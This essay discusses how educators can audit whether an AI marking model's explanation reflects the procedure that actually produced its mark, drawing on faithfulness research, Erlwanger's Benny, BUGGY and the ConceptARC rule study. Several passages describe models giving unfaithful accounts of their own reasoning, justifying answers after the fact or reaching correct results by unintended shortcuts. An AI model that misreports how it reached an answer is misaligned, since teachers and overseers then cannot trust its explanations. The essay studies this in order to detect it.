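# Reasoning audits for AI assessment: can experts tell from a model's explanation whether it understands or matches patterns?

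## What an explanation can be asked to show

A reasoning audit checks whether an AI model followed the procedure that its explanation describes. The term doesn't name an established standard. Such audits concern language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models can give a fluent reason for almost any answer they produce. Schools have started to use them for marking. *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* (Tushara, 2026) reports on Markly, a tool from Singapore's education ministry that helps teachers give detailed feedback on essays. In *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026), the model proposes scores and comments, and the instructor stays responsible for the final grade.

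That responsibility includes deciding how much to trust the comments. Suppose a pupil writes that 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.07. The model gives no marks and explains that the pupil counted up the decimal places in the two numbers, as one does when multiplying, and should have lined up the decimal points. An experienced teacher might have written the same comment. But the model could have produced it in at least two ways. It may have worked out from the pupil's answer and working how the pupil got 0.07, or it may have found that 0.07 does not match 0.7 and then produced the comment that usually goes with this mistake. The teacher sees the same mark and comment either way. The difference would show with another pupil, who worked out 0.7 correctly in the margin and then miscopied it as 0.07. A model that only matches the comment to the mistake would give this pupil the same comment, and the pupil would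 be sent for a lesson on decimal places that they do not need.

### How a model comes to write a reason

A language model handles text in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, selects one, adds it to the text and starts again. It produces both the mark and the reason this way. The underlying computation is arithmetic on very large arrays of numbers, and an explanation is more output from that arithmetic, not a record of it.

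Whether an explanation comes before or after the answer matters because each new token depends on the text before it. A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is text that the model writes before its final answer, so it can affect that answer. *Thinking*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, says that in a trace the model restates the problem, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and drops paths that fail.

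An explanation written after the answer cannot influence it, because the model has already produced the answer. The explanation may instead be shaped by the answer. If the model has already given a zero, it continues with something that fits a zero. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* (2026) uses a prompt for marking economics answers that requires the model to return a mark, the learning outcomes it judges the question to test, and a short justification. If the model fills in these items in the order listed, it writes the justification last.

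Whether an explanation comes before or after the answer does not settle whether it is accurate. An explanation written afterwards may be correct, and a trace written before the answer may have little to do with it. Researchers still disagree about whether traces count as reasoning at all. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) observe in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that people nonetheless tend to read traces as a record of how the model reached its answer.

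Most users never see the trace. Anthropic does not release the raw text but offers a summary written by a different model. On many Claude models, the summary is off unless a developer requests it. OpenAI also withholds the raw text and provides a summary on request, and Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement. Asking the model directly for its reasoning doesn't help much, because several recent Claude models may refuse.

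The reasoning that a company publishes can be far removed from what its model wrote. In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry. An OpenAI employee later said that the company had released the model's chain of thought. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the company had released a rewritten summary, which two human experts produced with the help of another model. Some models, including the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, have raw reasoning traces that anyone can read. With other models, a teacher has to ask both whether the summary matches the trace and whether the trace matches the process that produced the mark.

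### Faithful and plausible

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness. Plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process behind the model's output.

An explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a system in which one component makes the decision and a separate text generator adds the justification. The generator learns from explanations written by people to produce similar text, but nothing guarantees that this text matches what the deciding component did. Conversely, a program that awards essays one mark per fifty words might print "eight marks, because the essay has 400 words". That explanation accurately describes how the program chose the mark, though no teacher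 would accept it as a reason.

Jacovi and Goldberg consider it dangerous to mistake a convincing explanation for a faithful one. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reached its prediction. If it does not, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

They then conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in assessing its faithfulness. This is awkward for anyone who hopes to audit a model by showing its explanations to experts. People cannot tell by inspection whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model that well, they would not need the explanation. Their ratings measure plausibility instead. Knowing the correct answer does not help either, since a faithful explanation of a wrong answer should include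 the mistake that led to it.

An explanation can help people use a model well without being faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights words in the input as its "reasons". It highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided. So a trial in which teachers mark more accurately with explanations than without would show that the explanations are useful, but not whether they are faithful.

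This seems right as an argument about reading. The expert can also work out what the model would do on a new question if the explanation were true, and then check whether the model does it. Jacovi and Goldberg themselves mention a similar exercise, in which people predict a model's output from only the input and the explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against demanding perfect faithfulness. An explanation approximates the process it describes, so it loses information, and on some input it will not match that process. By 2020 researchers had shown by counterexample that one explanation method after another was unfaithful, which Jacovi and Goldberg thought unproductive. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a particular use, on a particular task or range of inputs.

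For the comment on 0.07, a teacher can ask whether the mark is right, whether the comment is good teaching, and whether it describes what the model did. Zero is the right mark, and the comment would help a pupil who really had counted decimal places, but neither fact shows how the model reached the mark. *LLM-as-Judge in Education* sensibly scores "mark defensibility" and "justification quality" separately, but a justification could do well on both and still be made up. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* comes closer to the third question with a requirement it calls rubric faithfulness. Each score should be traceable to explicit criteria in the marking scheme, though a score can fit a criterion the model didn't use to produce it.

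How a model reaches its marks matters when most of them won't be checked. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that it is more productive to discuss what models can do than to discount it because of how they do it. That is defensible in mathematics, where anyone with the skill can check a proof without knowing where it came from. A mark is harder to check, because the only direct way is to mark the work again, which takes the time the tool was meant to save. A school that lets a model mark thousands of scripts will therefore recheck only a few. For the rest, it relies on the model working as it did on the checked ones, and an explanation is attractive because it seems to describe how the model worked.

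### What teachers mean by understanding

A reader who finds the comment on 0.07 convincing may also credit the model with understanding the pupil. Education researchers were thinking about what such understanding involves long before language models existed.

Shulman (1986), in *Those Who Understand*, looked at how American states had tested teachers. California's examination of 1875 gave 50 of its 1,000 points to the theory and practice of teaching and nearly all the rest to subject matter. By the 1980s the emphasis had reversed, and one state's list of teacher competencies covered planning, management and cultural awareness without mentioning any subject. Shulman thought both approaches missed a kind of knowledge particular to teachers, which he named pedagogical content knowledge. It includes the examples and analogies that make a topic comprehensible, a sense of what makes it easy or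 hard, the misconceptions that pupils of different ages bring to it, and ways of changing them. He proposed an examination that a biology teacher would pass but a biology graduate could fail, with questions such as how preadolescents are most likely to misunderstand photosynthesis and what would help them.

Pedagogical understanding here means knowing how people learn a subject, including why a learner made an error, what that learner will do next and what would help. Being able to add 0.3 and 0.4 does not show that a model has any of this knowledge.

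*Relational Understanding and Instrumental Understanding* (Skemp, 1976) makes a different distinction, between two things that people call understanding. Relational understanding is knowing both what to do and why. Instrumental understanding is having "rules without reasons". Skemp, a British researcher in mathematics education, helped a boy who had learned to find the third angle of a triangle by adding the two known angles and subtracting the sum from 180 degrees. The boy got ten questions right this way. When the exercise moved on to exterior angles, he kept using the same method and got the next five wrong. Until then, his page would have looked like that of a pupil who knew why the method worked. The exterior-angle questions were separating items, which are questions on which two procedures give different answers.

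Skemp saw value in instrumental understanding. It is often quicker and more reliable, and he noted that even mathematicians who know the reasons behind a rule apply it mechanically much of the time. But he worried that an observer cannot easily tell the two kinds of understanding apart. He compared them to two visitors to a town, one who has memorised a few routes and one who has a mental map. Someone watching either of them walk from A to B would see the same walk. Skemp wrote that the marks a pupil makes on paper are a very poor guide to the mental processes behind them, and that the best way to find out about those processes is almost certainly to talk with the pupil.

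### Benny

Erlwanger (1973) did this in *Benny's Conception of Rules and Answers in IPI Mathematics*. Benny, who was twelve, had learned mathematics since second grade through Individually Prescribed Instruction (IPI), an American programme in which pupils worked through material alone and had to score at least 80 per cent on a test before moving on. Erlwanger had come to the school to help children who were struggling, but Benny did not seem to be one of them. He was among the fastest in his class, and his teacher regarded him as one of her best mathematics pupils.

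Conversations with Benny showed that he turned fractions into decimals by adding the top number to the bottom number and then deciding where to put the decimal point. So 2/10 became 1.2, 9/10 became 1.9 and 400/400 became 8.00. By this rule 4/11 and 11/4 both came to 1.5, which did not bother him. To add decimals, he added the digits and then gave the answer as many decimal places as the question had in total, so he got .07 for .3 + .4. That way of placing the point is correct for multiplication, so he got the right answer of 3.2 for 8 × .4, and a test made up only of multiplications would not have revealed his mistakes.

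The programme's marking hid all this. An aide checked Benny's answers against a key that listed one answer per question and returned the work to him, so his teacher learned of a problem only if Benny raised it. When he scored below 80 per cent, he looked for the pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to fit, a process he described as "a wild goose chase". Erlwanger concluded that the tests rewarded correct answers however pupils had obtained them. Remedial lessons over eight weeks helped only partly. Five weeks later Benny still answered .07 for .3 + .4 but .7 for 3/10 + 4/10, and he saw no conflict between the two.

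In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, Benny's explanations were faithful but not plausible. They described what he did, though they would convince nobody who knows decimals. The best evidence that they were faithful is that Erlwanger gave him one fraction after another, and Benny kept giving the answers that followed from his stated rule. Erlwanger studied only one child, so his study cannot show how common such pupils are, only that a pupil can get good test scores and make steady progress with thoroughly wrong rules.

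Only part of the method carries over to a language model. Talking with a pupil works because a pupil can usually give some account of the steps he took, but it is unclear whether a model can. Posing new questions and comparing the answers with the stated rule works for both.

Benny also shows why it would be a mistake to sort people or models into those who understand and those who do not. He knew that 2 + 3 equals 3 + 2, because the numbers are "switched", but he also switched 2/1 into 1/2 and took the two to be equal. The first answer alone would suggest he understood that order does not matter in addition. An editor's note to the study suggests that he was attending to patterns on the printed page more than to arithmetic. Pattern matching in this sense means reaching an answer from surface features that usually go with it, without using the relation that makes it right. Skemp's boy with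 the triangles was closer to understanding, because his rule was mathematically sound and he only misjudged where it applied.

Understanding and pattern matching are therefore better seen as the ends of a range. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who worked on the study of false trust, told Quanta Magazine that reasoning models sit "somewhere in the middle", nearer to pattern matching. This is his working hypothesis, and others in the field reject it. Even if it is correct, it describes models in general, so a teacher could not use it to decide what happened with one sum. An audit can, however, test whether the model's diagnosis changes on decimal sums like this one when the pupil's working points to a different cause.

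## Stating the claimed procedure and its rivals

Nobody can test an explanation that fits every possible answer. Suppose a pupil writes 52 − 17 = 45, and a model's explanation is that the pupil has a weak grasp of place value. That may be true, but it would fit almost any other wrong answer too. "The pupil takes the smaller digit from the larger in each column" is more useful, because a reader can use it to predict the pupil's answer to the next subtraction and then check the prediction.

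The auditor therefore starts by rewriting the explanation as a claimed procedure, a list of steps precise enough to predict answers to new questions. The auditor then looks for rival procedures, other methods that give the same answers on the cases seen so far.

### Two ways to get 45

To work out 52 − 17, a pupil who knows the standard method borrows a ten because 7 is more than 2. The 2 becomes 12, the 5 in the tens column becomes 4, and the answer is 35. A pupil who takes the smaller digit from the larger works out 7 − 2 = 5 and 5 − 1 = 4, and writes 45. A pupil who borrows but forgets to reduce the tens works out 12 − 7 = 5 and 5 − 1 = 4, and also writes 45. The last two pupils need different lessons, because one doesn't borrow at all and the other leaves out a single step.

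A little algebra shows why the answers coincide. Call the top units digit *t* and the bottom one *b*, where *b* is larger. Taking the smaller from the larger gives *b* − *t*, and borrowing gives 10 + *t* − *b*. The two are equal only when *b* − *t* = 5. Of the 45 pairs of digits that require borrowing, just five have a gap of five, so 52 − 17 was an unlucky choice of sum. Changing one digit is enough to separate the diagnoses:

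| Sum | Correct answer | Takes smaller digit from larger | Borrows, does not reduce the tens | Reduces the tens, then takes smaller from larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 − 12 | 45 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| 52 − 17 | 35 | 45 | 45 | 35 |
| 53 − 17 | 36 | 44 | 46 | 34 |

*Repair Theory* (Brown and VanLehn, 1980) lists the error in the last column in an appendix of subtraction errors. A pupil who makes this error still gets 52 − 17 right, so that sum does not reveal it. Two other errors can give the same wrong answer to 52 − 17. The sum 57 − 12 reveals none of the three, because it needs no borrowing.

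### Brown and Burton's bugs

Much of this way of thinking about errors comes from John Seely Brown and Richard Burton, who borrowed the word "bug" from programming for a systematic fault in a pupil's procedure. *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills* (Brown and Burton, 1978) describes a computer model that breaks a skill such as subtraction into component procedures. Each component can have faulty versions, and the program swaps these in to see which reproduce a pupil's answers. Brown and Burton used it to diagnose 1,300 school students from a database of 20,000 test items. The program could also generate diagnostic tests and evaluate how well an existing exam diagnosed bugs.

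An earlier report, *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977), shows why they thought this worth the trouble. It describes a boy who, whenever a column added up to ten or more, wrote down the digit he should have carried and dropped the other one. His teacher spent much of a school year believing that his arithmetic was random. Given a word problem about a family's car journey, he correctly saw that he had to add 2975 and 1828, but answered 3191. The teacher saw only the answer and concluded that he had trouble with word problems as well.

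To teach people to diagnose such pupils, the researchers built a game called BUGGY, in which the computer plays a pupil with a hidden bug. In one session it gave 17 + 5 = 13 as its example. A team of teachers tried two similar sums and decided that the pupil was adding the carried digit back into the same column, so that 7 + 5 = 12 became 1 + 2 = 3. This accounted for every answer they had seen. The game then asked them to predict the pupil's answer to 21 + 39. Their rule gives 51, but the pupil's answer was 15. When they tried longer numbers, the pupil gave 21 for 51 + 1707. Adding up all the digits, regardless of column, gives each of the pupil's answers.

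The teachers had tested their idea only on sums much like the first, which Brown and colleagues call a poor diagnostic strategy. BUGGY also asked players to describe the bug in words, but it did not score the description because no program at the time could understand it. To succeed, players had to answer five test sums exactly as the pupil would. This is also a good rule for auditing a language model, even though programs can now read the descriptions.

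Brown and VanLehn set a similarly strict standard. Saying that a pupil has a certain bug means predicting which questions the pupil will get wrong and the digits of each wrong answer, and they accepted a bug only if it generated the answers to an entire test. They also found it easy to invent plausible stories about how a pupil could have acquired a given bug, and had constructed several for each one, which suggests that a plausible story is weak evidence by itself.

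A list of rivals can still miss the right one. *The Trouble With Error Patterns* (Orey and Burton, 1992) reports that programs for diagnosing subtraction errors failed on about half of the children they analysed. Some errors don't come from a faulty procedure at all, because pupils also make mistakes through lapses of attention or because they don't know their number facts well enough (Vermeulen et al., 2020). A pupil who writes 46 for 53 − 17 may know how to borrow but have forgotten to reduce the tens this once. A few more sums of the same kind would help to show whether it was a slip, and an auditor should allow for the answer "none of these".

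### From the pupil's procedure to the model's

The claims so far are about the pupil, but a reasoning audit requires a claim about the model. The two are easy to confuse. A model could be right about the pupil without having worked it out from the pupil's answer, as with the comment on 0.07.

Suppose the model gives this diagnosis for 52 − 17 = 45 and explains that it compared the pupil's answer with the results of common errors. Written as steps, the claimed procedure might be:

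1. Work out the correct answer.
2. Work out what each common error would give on this sum.
3. Name every error that gives the pupil's answer.
4. If there is more than one, say so or suggest another sum.

In an obvious and much shorter rival procedure, the model detects that the answer is wrong and that the sum needs borrowing, then writes the comment that most often goes with such sums. This comment would be right quite often, because researchers have often observed the smaller-from-larger error in many educational settings (Vermeulen et al.).

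To tell the two procedures apart, the auditor shows the model a pupil's answer of 53 − 17 = 46. The model should say that the pupil borrowed without reducing the tens if it follows the claimed procedure, and repeat the comment about smaller and larger digits if it follows the rival. An answer of 44 would not help, because both procedures lead to the same comment.

The original answer is already some evidence. A model that had carried out all four steps on 52 − 17 = 45 would have found two errors that fit. If the model confidently named only one, it skipped a step, its list of common errors was too short, or the explanation is wrong. An expert who reads only the comment could easily miss this, because the diagnosis is reasonable.

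Before running the test, the auditor should write down these predictions and the result that would count against the claim. Otherwise it is too easy to defend the explanation afterwards. If the model gets 46 wrong, someone can always say that the layout of the sum confused it, or that "smaller from larger" was a loose way of describing a borrowing error. Either could be true, but it would be a new claim that needs its own test. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, asks researchers to make several such decisions in advance, including when to stop collecting data. A model can also give different answers to the same question, so the auditor should decide beforehand how often to repeat each item and how many misses to allow before rejecting the claim. The number of different items needed depends on the verdict the auditor wants to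 reach.

### Why answers alone cannot prove a procedure

Even if the model behaves as claimed on every problem in a finite test, other procedures could produce the same results. For example, if the test leaves out 91 − 46, a procedure that follows the claimed steps on every tested problem but does something else on 91 − 46 fits the results equally well. Adding 91 − 46 to the test rules out that rival, but there are always others like it for the problems still untested.

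The philosopher Ned Block takes this to an extreme in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He imagines every conversation that people could type in an hour, an enormous but finite number. Programmers store all the conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. After each further sentence, it finds a stored conversation that matches the whole exchange so far and again types the next line, until the hour is up. The machine can chat sensibly about anything, yet Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking.

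He was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone types. If the machine could have this capacity and still lack intelligence, then intelligence must also depend on how a system produces its replies.

Some philosophers and computer scientists dispute the example. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that the table need not come from people thinking up replies. If someone had a program that modelled a human mind, an automatic process could convert it into a table with the same behaviour, and McDermott argues that we should then grant the table whatever mental states we granted the program. *Behaviorism and psychologism* contends that the fault lies in the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. An audit can leave this dispute open because its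 aim is to identify the procedure that produced an answer, and looking up a diagnosis is a different procedure from working it out, whether or not either counts as intelligent.

Block's machine shows that good answers never guarantee a particular procedure. He considers the objection that an hour's conversation would require about 10<sup>1500</sup> stored strings, more than the number of particles in the universe, and replies that the machine only has to be logically possible. A real model could not store that many strings, and the argument gives no reason to think that any actual model works by looking everything up.

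A model could store a full table of two-digit subtractions. There are only 4,095 that don't go below zero, and they would fit on a few sheets of paper. For ten-digit numbers there are about 40 billion billion, far too many to store. If a model correctly diagnoses errors in long subtractions that nobody is likely to have written down before, the auditor can rule out pure lookup. For short subtractions, lookup remains a serious rival explanation.

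Block mentions a more realistic machine that combines a small number of stored conversations with a bag of tricks. This is closer to what an auditor should worry about. A model might store the usual comments on common sums and apply rough rules to the rest, and it would then do well on a test of textbook examples.

Experience with children helps keep the list of rivals short. Brown and VanLehn used the term "star-bugs" for procedures so absurd that expert diagnosticians agree no pupil will ever follow them. An auditor can likewise ignore the rival that goes wrong only on 91 − 46, unless they have reason to suspect it. But teachers' sense of what is absurd comes from years of watching children, so it may be a poor guide to models, which learned very differently.

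### Evidence about the process in educational testing

Testing specialists have long faced a similar problem, because a pupil can answer a reasoning question correctly from memory. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three American professional associations publish, treat validity as an argument for a particular interpretation of a score. The evidence can come from the content of the test, its internal structure, its relation to other measures, the consequences of using it, and response processes. Response-process evidence concerns whether test takers use the mental operations that the interpretation assumes. Benny, the boy with the decimal rules, had good scores, but his school lacked this kind of evidence. Zumbo, Maddox and Care observe that assessment researchers have reached no consensus on what response-process data are.

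*From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) applies the framework to language models. A test that is valid for people is not necessarily valid for a model that can give plausible answers to it, because the score could mean something different for a different kind of respondent. One threat Lin lists is "mechanistic substitution", in which a model produces its output by predicting the next token rather than through the psychological process that the score is supposed to reflect. Lin's example is a model that agrees it feels anxious in social situations because those words tend to occur together.

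This makes sense for anxiety, but it is too general for diagnosing a subtraction error. A language model generates text by predicting tokens whether or not it has compared the pupil's answer with several possible errors. The auditor needs to know which computation produced the prediction, and the separating items are more informative about that than the fact that the model predicts tokens.

In Lin's 2026 workflow, too, the evidence required depends on the claim. If researchers use a model only as a tool, for example to sort texts into categories, response-process evidence does not apply, and they can mostly rely on accuracy and agreement with human coders. If they attribute a psychological property to the model, Lin requires response-process evidence. If they claim that the model works as a human mind does, they also need experiments that interfere with its internal mechanism. Lin calls it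 a category error to use tool-level evidence for a claim about the model itself. A marking model that agrees with teachers on 500 scripts has passed a test as a tool, but this doesn't show that it understands why pupils go wrong. Even for a tool, agreement on the checked scripts is weak evidence of how well it marks unusual scripts that a school leaves unchecked.

Machine scoring adds a complication because a marked test involves two processes, the pupil answering the question and the marker applying the marking scheme. In *Validity Arguments for Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2024), Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues at the American testing organisation ETS extend response-process evidence to the marker. Researchers can ask human markers to think aloud as they mark. Older scoring programs combine measures of features such as grammar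 and organisation in a statistical formula, so an expert can inspect how much each feature counts. A language model that receives a marking scheme and returns a score has no such formula, and Casabianca and colleagues conclude that its scores need more extensive evidence.

Their list for such models includes having experts annotate responses at each score level, review how the model handles atypical responses, and evaluate its chain of thought. Reviewing atypical responses is the most useful for an audit because a shortcut is likely to fail on unusual work. Evaluating the chain of thought provides limited evidence because, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued, experts' approval shows only that the explanation is plausible.

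### Justified steps or length and key terms

Suppose the claimed procedure, taken from a marking model's explanation, is to give credit for each justified step in a mathematical argument. The rival procedure is to give credit for length and key terms. The two will often produce similar marks on ordinary scripts, since pupils who can justify their steps tend to write more and use the right vocabulary. Length is an irrelevant feature here, meaning a property of the work that affects the mark but is not part of what the question assesses. The same concern applies to human markers. *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement* (Chambers and Cunningham, 2022) investigated whether expert judges attend to such features, including handwriting and spelling, when they compare pupils' work.

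For example, an exam question might be "Show that the sum of two odd numbers is always even", with one mark each for writing both numbers in general form, adding them correctly, and showing that the total is a multiple of two. One pupil writes only "(2*a* + 1) + (2*b* + 1) = 2(*a* + *b* + 1), where *a* and *b* are whole numbers". Another fills half a page, defining odd and even numbers, mentioning parity and integers, checking that 3 + 5 = 8 and 7 + 9 = 16, and concluding "therefore the sum must always be even". Under the claimed procedure, the short script gets three marks and the long one gets none, because a few examples do not prove a general statement. Under the rival, the long script scores higher.

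If the model gives the long script a higher mark, that is evidence against the claim. If it gives the short one a higher mark, the rival in its pure form has failed, but the model might still give credit for justified steps and then add a little for length. To detect this, the auditor needs pairs of scripts that contain the same steps and differ only in length, or only in vocabulary, as in some experiments that alter essays. The auditor should also state in the plan how large a difference would matter. A difference of one mark is large when the maximum is three, but when the maximum is a hundred it may be smaller than the difference between two teachers' marks.

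The claim also depends on what counts as a justified step. Some teachers would take off a mark if the pupil didn't state that *a* + *b* + 1 is a whole number. The auditor has to settle this with them before giving the model either script, or a disagreement about the marking scheme will look like a fault in the model's reasoning.

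## How experts review an explanation

Once the auditor has written down the claimed procedure and its rivals, they can ask experts to read the model's explanations. Experts can notice that a diagnosis does not fit the pupil's work, or that a stated method works only by luck, and they can think of rivals that the auditor missed. Their approval does not show that an explanation is faithful. How useful their judgements are depends on how the auditor runs the review.

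### Who reviews, and what they see

Subject experts can tell whether each step is right. For *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), they graded full written solutions to the six problems of that year's USA Math Olympiad. Earlier tests had covered only final answers. The best model scored 25% and the others under 5%. Newer models passed those scores long ago, but grading the whole solution is still good practice.

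A mathematician may not know whether a nine-year-old would make the error a model describes, so a review of diagnoses also needs teachers. People who study language models bring a different kind of knowledge. For *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025), two specialists in model reasoning labelled reasoning traces as faithful or unfaithful. For each trace they called unfaithful, they marked the steps most at fault and recorded whether the model had justified an answer it already had or had written a spurious chain of steps.

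One sensible approach is then to show reviewers the question, the pupil's work and the explanation, but hide the model's mark or answer. Each reviewer writes down the answer that follows from the explanation before seeing the model's. If the reviewers reach different answers, the explanation is too vague to test. If they all reach the same answer but the model gave a different one, the explanation does not account for the model's answer.

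It also helps to mix in explanations by teachers and hide who wrote each one, though style can reveal the source. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, examined a study in which three students of Korean language and literature scored six student essays and 24 by language models. The essays were unlabeled, and the raters recorded who they thought had written each one. The models' essays averaged 18.35 points more out of 100, and spelling and suitable register accounted for 8.19 of those points. All 72 ratings of the models' spelling were the maximum score. Flawless spelling could have both earned marks and suggested that a model wrote the essay, and reviewers couldn't see this from a total score. They should therefore score each criterion separately.

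*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) notes that human raters are prone to fatigue, inconsistency and halo effects, in which a good impression of one quality improves the rater's view of the others. According to the paper, these problems get worse as marking schemes become more detailed.

The auditor can also plant explanations of known origin among those under review. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) used a human-labelled collection that had only 340 unfaithful traces, which was too few. It added more by giving a model the correct answer to a maths problem and telling it to write a justification. It then compared these texts with traces in which the same model had solved the problem itself and reached the same correct answer. If reviewers cannot tell the two kinds apart, their opinion on whether the other explanations are faithful deserves little weight.

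### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two teachers independently judge whether each of 100 diagnoses fits the pupil's work, and they agree on 84. That sounds good, but it depends on how often they say yes. If each accepts 90 of the 100, then even by accepting at random they would both say yes on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the diagnoses and both say no on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Chance alone would give 82% agreement. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between raters, corrects for this:

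κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.11. It is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. If each teacher had accepted 50 diagnoses instead of 90, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 84 agreements would give a kappa of 0.68.

The teachers saw so few bad diagnoses that they had little opportunity to show they could recognise one. The low figure therefore doesn't mean that they were careless. For this reason, an auditor should include plenty of doubtful explanations.

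Marks on a scale need a different version of kappa, because the disagreement between a 3 and a 4 is smaller than that between a 1 and a 6. Quadratic weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a gap of five marks counts 25 times as much as a gap of one.

The auditor should calculate agreement before the reviewers talk to each other. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, the two specialists reached very high kappas, between 0.81 and 0.97, but this was after several rounds of a procedure meant to make their labels consistent. Even independent reviewers can agree because they share a mistaken idea of what an unfaithful trace looks like.

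Automatic methods can disagree badly about the same traces. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which Young applied three methods of classifying faithfulness to the same 10,276 cases. The share classified as faithful differed by up to 12.9 percentage points between methods. For cases in which a hint tested whether the model would defer to the user, kappa fell as low as 0.06, which is so little agreement that the methods were probably measuring different things.

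After calculating agreement, the reviewers can discuss the cases they disagreed on. The auditor should keep the original labels, note why anyone changed their mind, and report any unresolved cases. In a diagnosis, a case may stay unresolved simply because the pupil's work fits two errors.

### Right answers from unintended rules

Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) at the Santa Fe Institute ran an unusually thorough review of this kind in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They used 480 puzzles from a collection called ConceptARC. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. The designers wrote 30 puzzles for each of 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside. They reasoned, according to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V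 On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), that a solver who did well across many variations of a concept must have a robust understanding of it.

Beger and colleagues tested that assumption with three models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. In the text version, the digits 0 to 9 stand for the colours. At its best setting, o3 produced the right grid for 77.1% of the text puzzles. People who saw the puzzles as pictures in an earlier study got 73.0% right. By score alone, o3 matched people at abstract reasoning.

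But each model also had to state its rule in words, and the researchers read the rules. One member of the team compared each rule with the one the designers had in mind, a second member checked the classification, and the team discussed disagreements until it reached consensus. They used three main categories:

- A *correct-intended* rule captures the idea that the designers had in mind.
- A *correct-unintended* rule works on all the examples in the puzzle but relies on something else.
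- An *incorrect* rule fails on the examples.

In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude's rule was to remove the topmost and bottommost coloured regions, which is correct and intended. o3's rule was to delete all the smallest objects, which does not fit the examples. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour number, and remove the first two. This fitted every example, but the numbers were only labels, and nobody looking at a picture would rank red below green. The reviewers classed the rule as correct but unintended, although it produced the wrong grid on the test.

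An unintended rule can also give the right grid. In a puzzle about picking the colour in the middle, Claude's rule was to take the colours that appear least often and return the one with the second-smallest number. That colour happened to be the middle one.

The table covers text puzzles with medium reasoning effort and access to Python. In this setting, o3 scored slightly below its best. The last four columns break down only the correct grids.

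| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People (pictures) | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, against about 7% for people. The reviewers could not classify nearly a fifth of the rules that people gave, and if all of those were unintended or incorrect, the human figure would rise to 26%. That is unlikely, and the gap is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people would also take shortcuts with numbers if they saw digits instead of pictures. They reply that they are challenging the inference from a high score to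 humanlike abstraction, which fails whether or not people would take those shortcuts.

To check reliability, four annotators independently classified 192 rules. They agreed on 84.8% on average, with a mean kappa of 0.70. This is well above the roughly 49% agreement that these figures imply would occur by chance, so the categories were reasonably clear. The researchers do not report hiding whether a rule came from a person or a model. Hiding it would have been difficult, since people tended to write about objects and shapes, and models about cells, rows and values.

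With pictures, by contrast, o3 and Gemini stated the intended rule more often than they produced the right grid. Even with Python, o3 produced the right grid for only 29.2% of the puzzles, but it stated the intended rule for 40.0%. Gemini produced the right grid for 5.8% and stated the rule for 23.5%. The models often misread the size of a grid or put an object slightly out of place. Beger and colleagues conclude that accuracy can overstate a model's competence on text and understate it on images.

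Their figures allow the same count for text. o3 stated the intended rule for about 57% of all puzzles and got 75.6% of the grids right. Gemini's figures were about 46% and 60.4%, and Claude's were about 57% and 55.0%, so accuracy overstated the competence of o3 and Gemini. The finding about images also matters for marking, because a model that misreads a handwritten 7 as a 1 may use a good method and still diagnose the wrong error.

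### Whether the rule produced the answer

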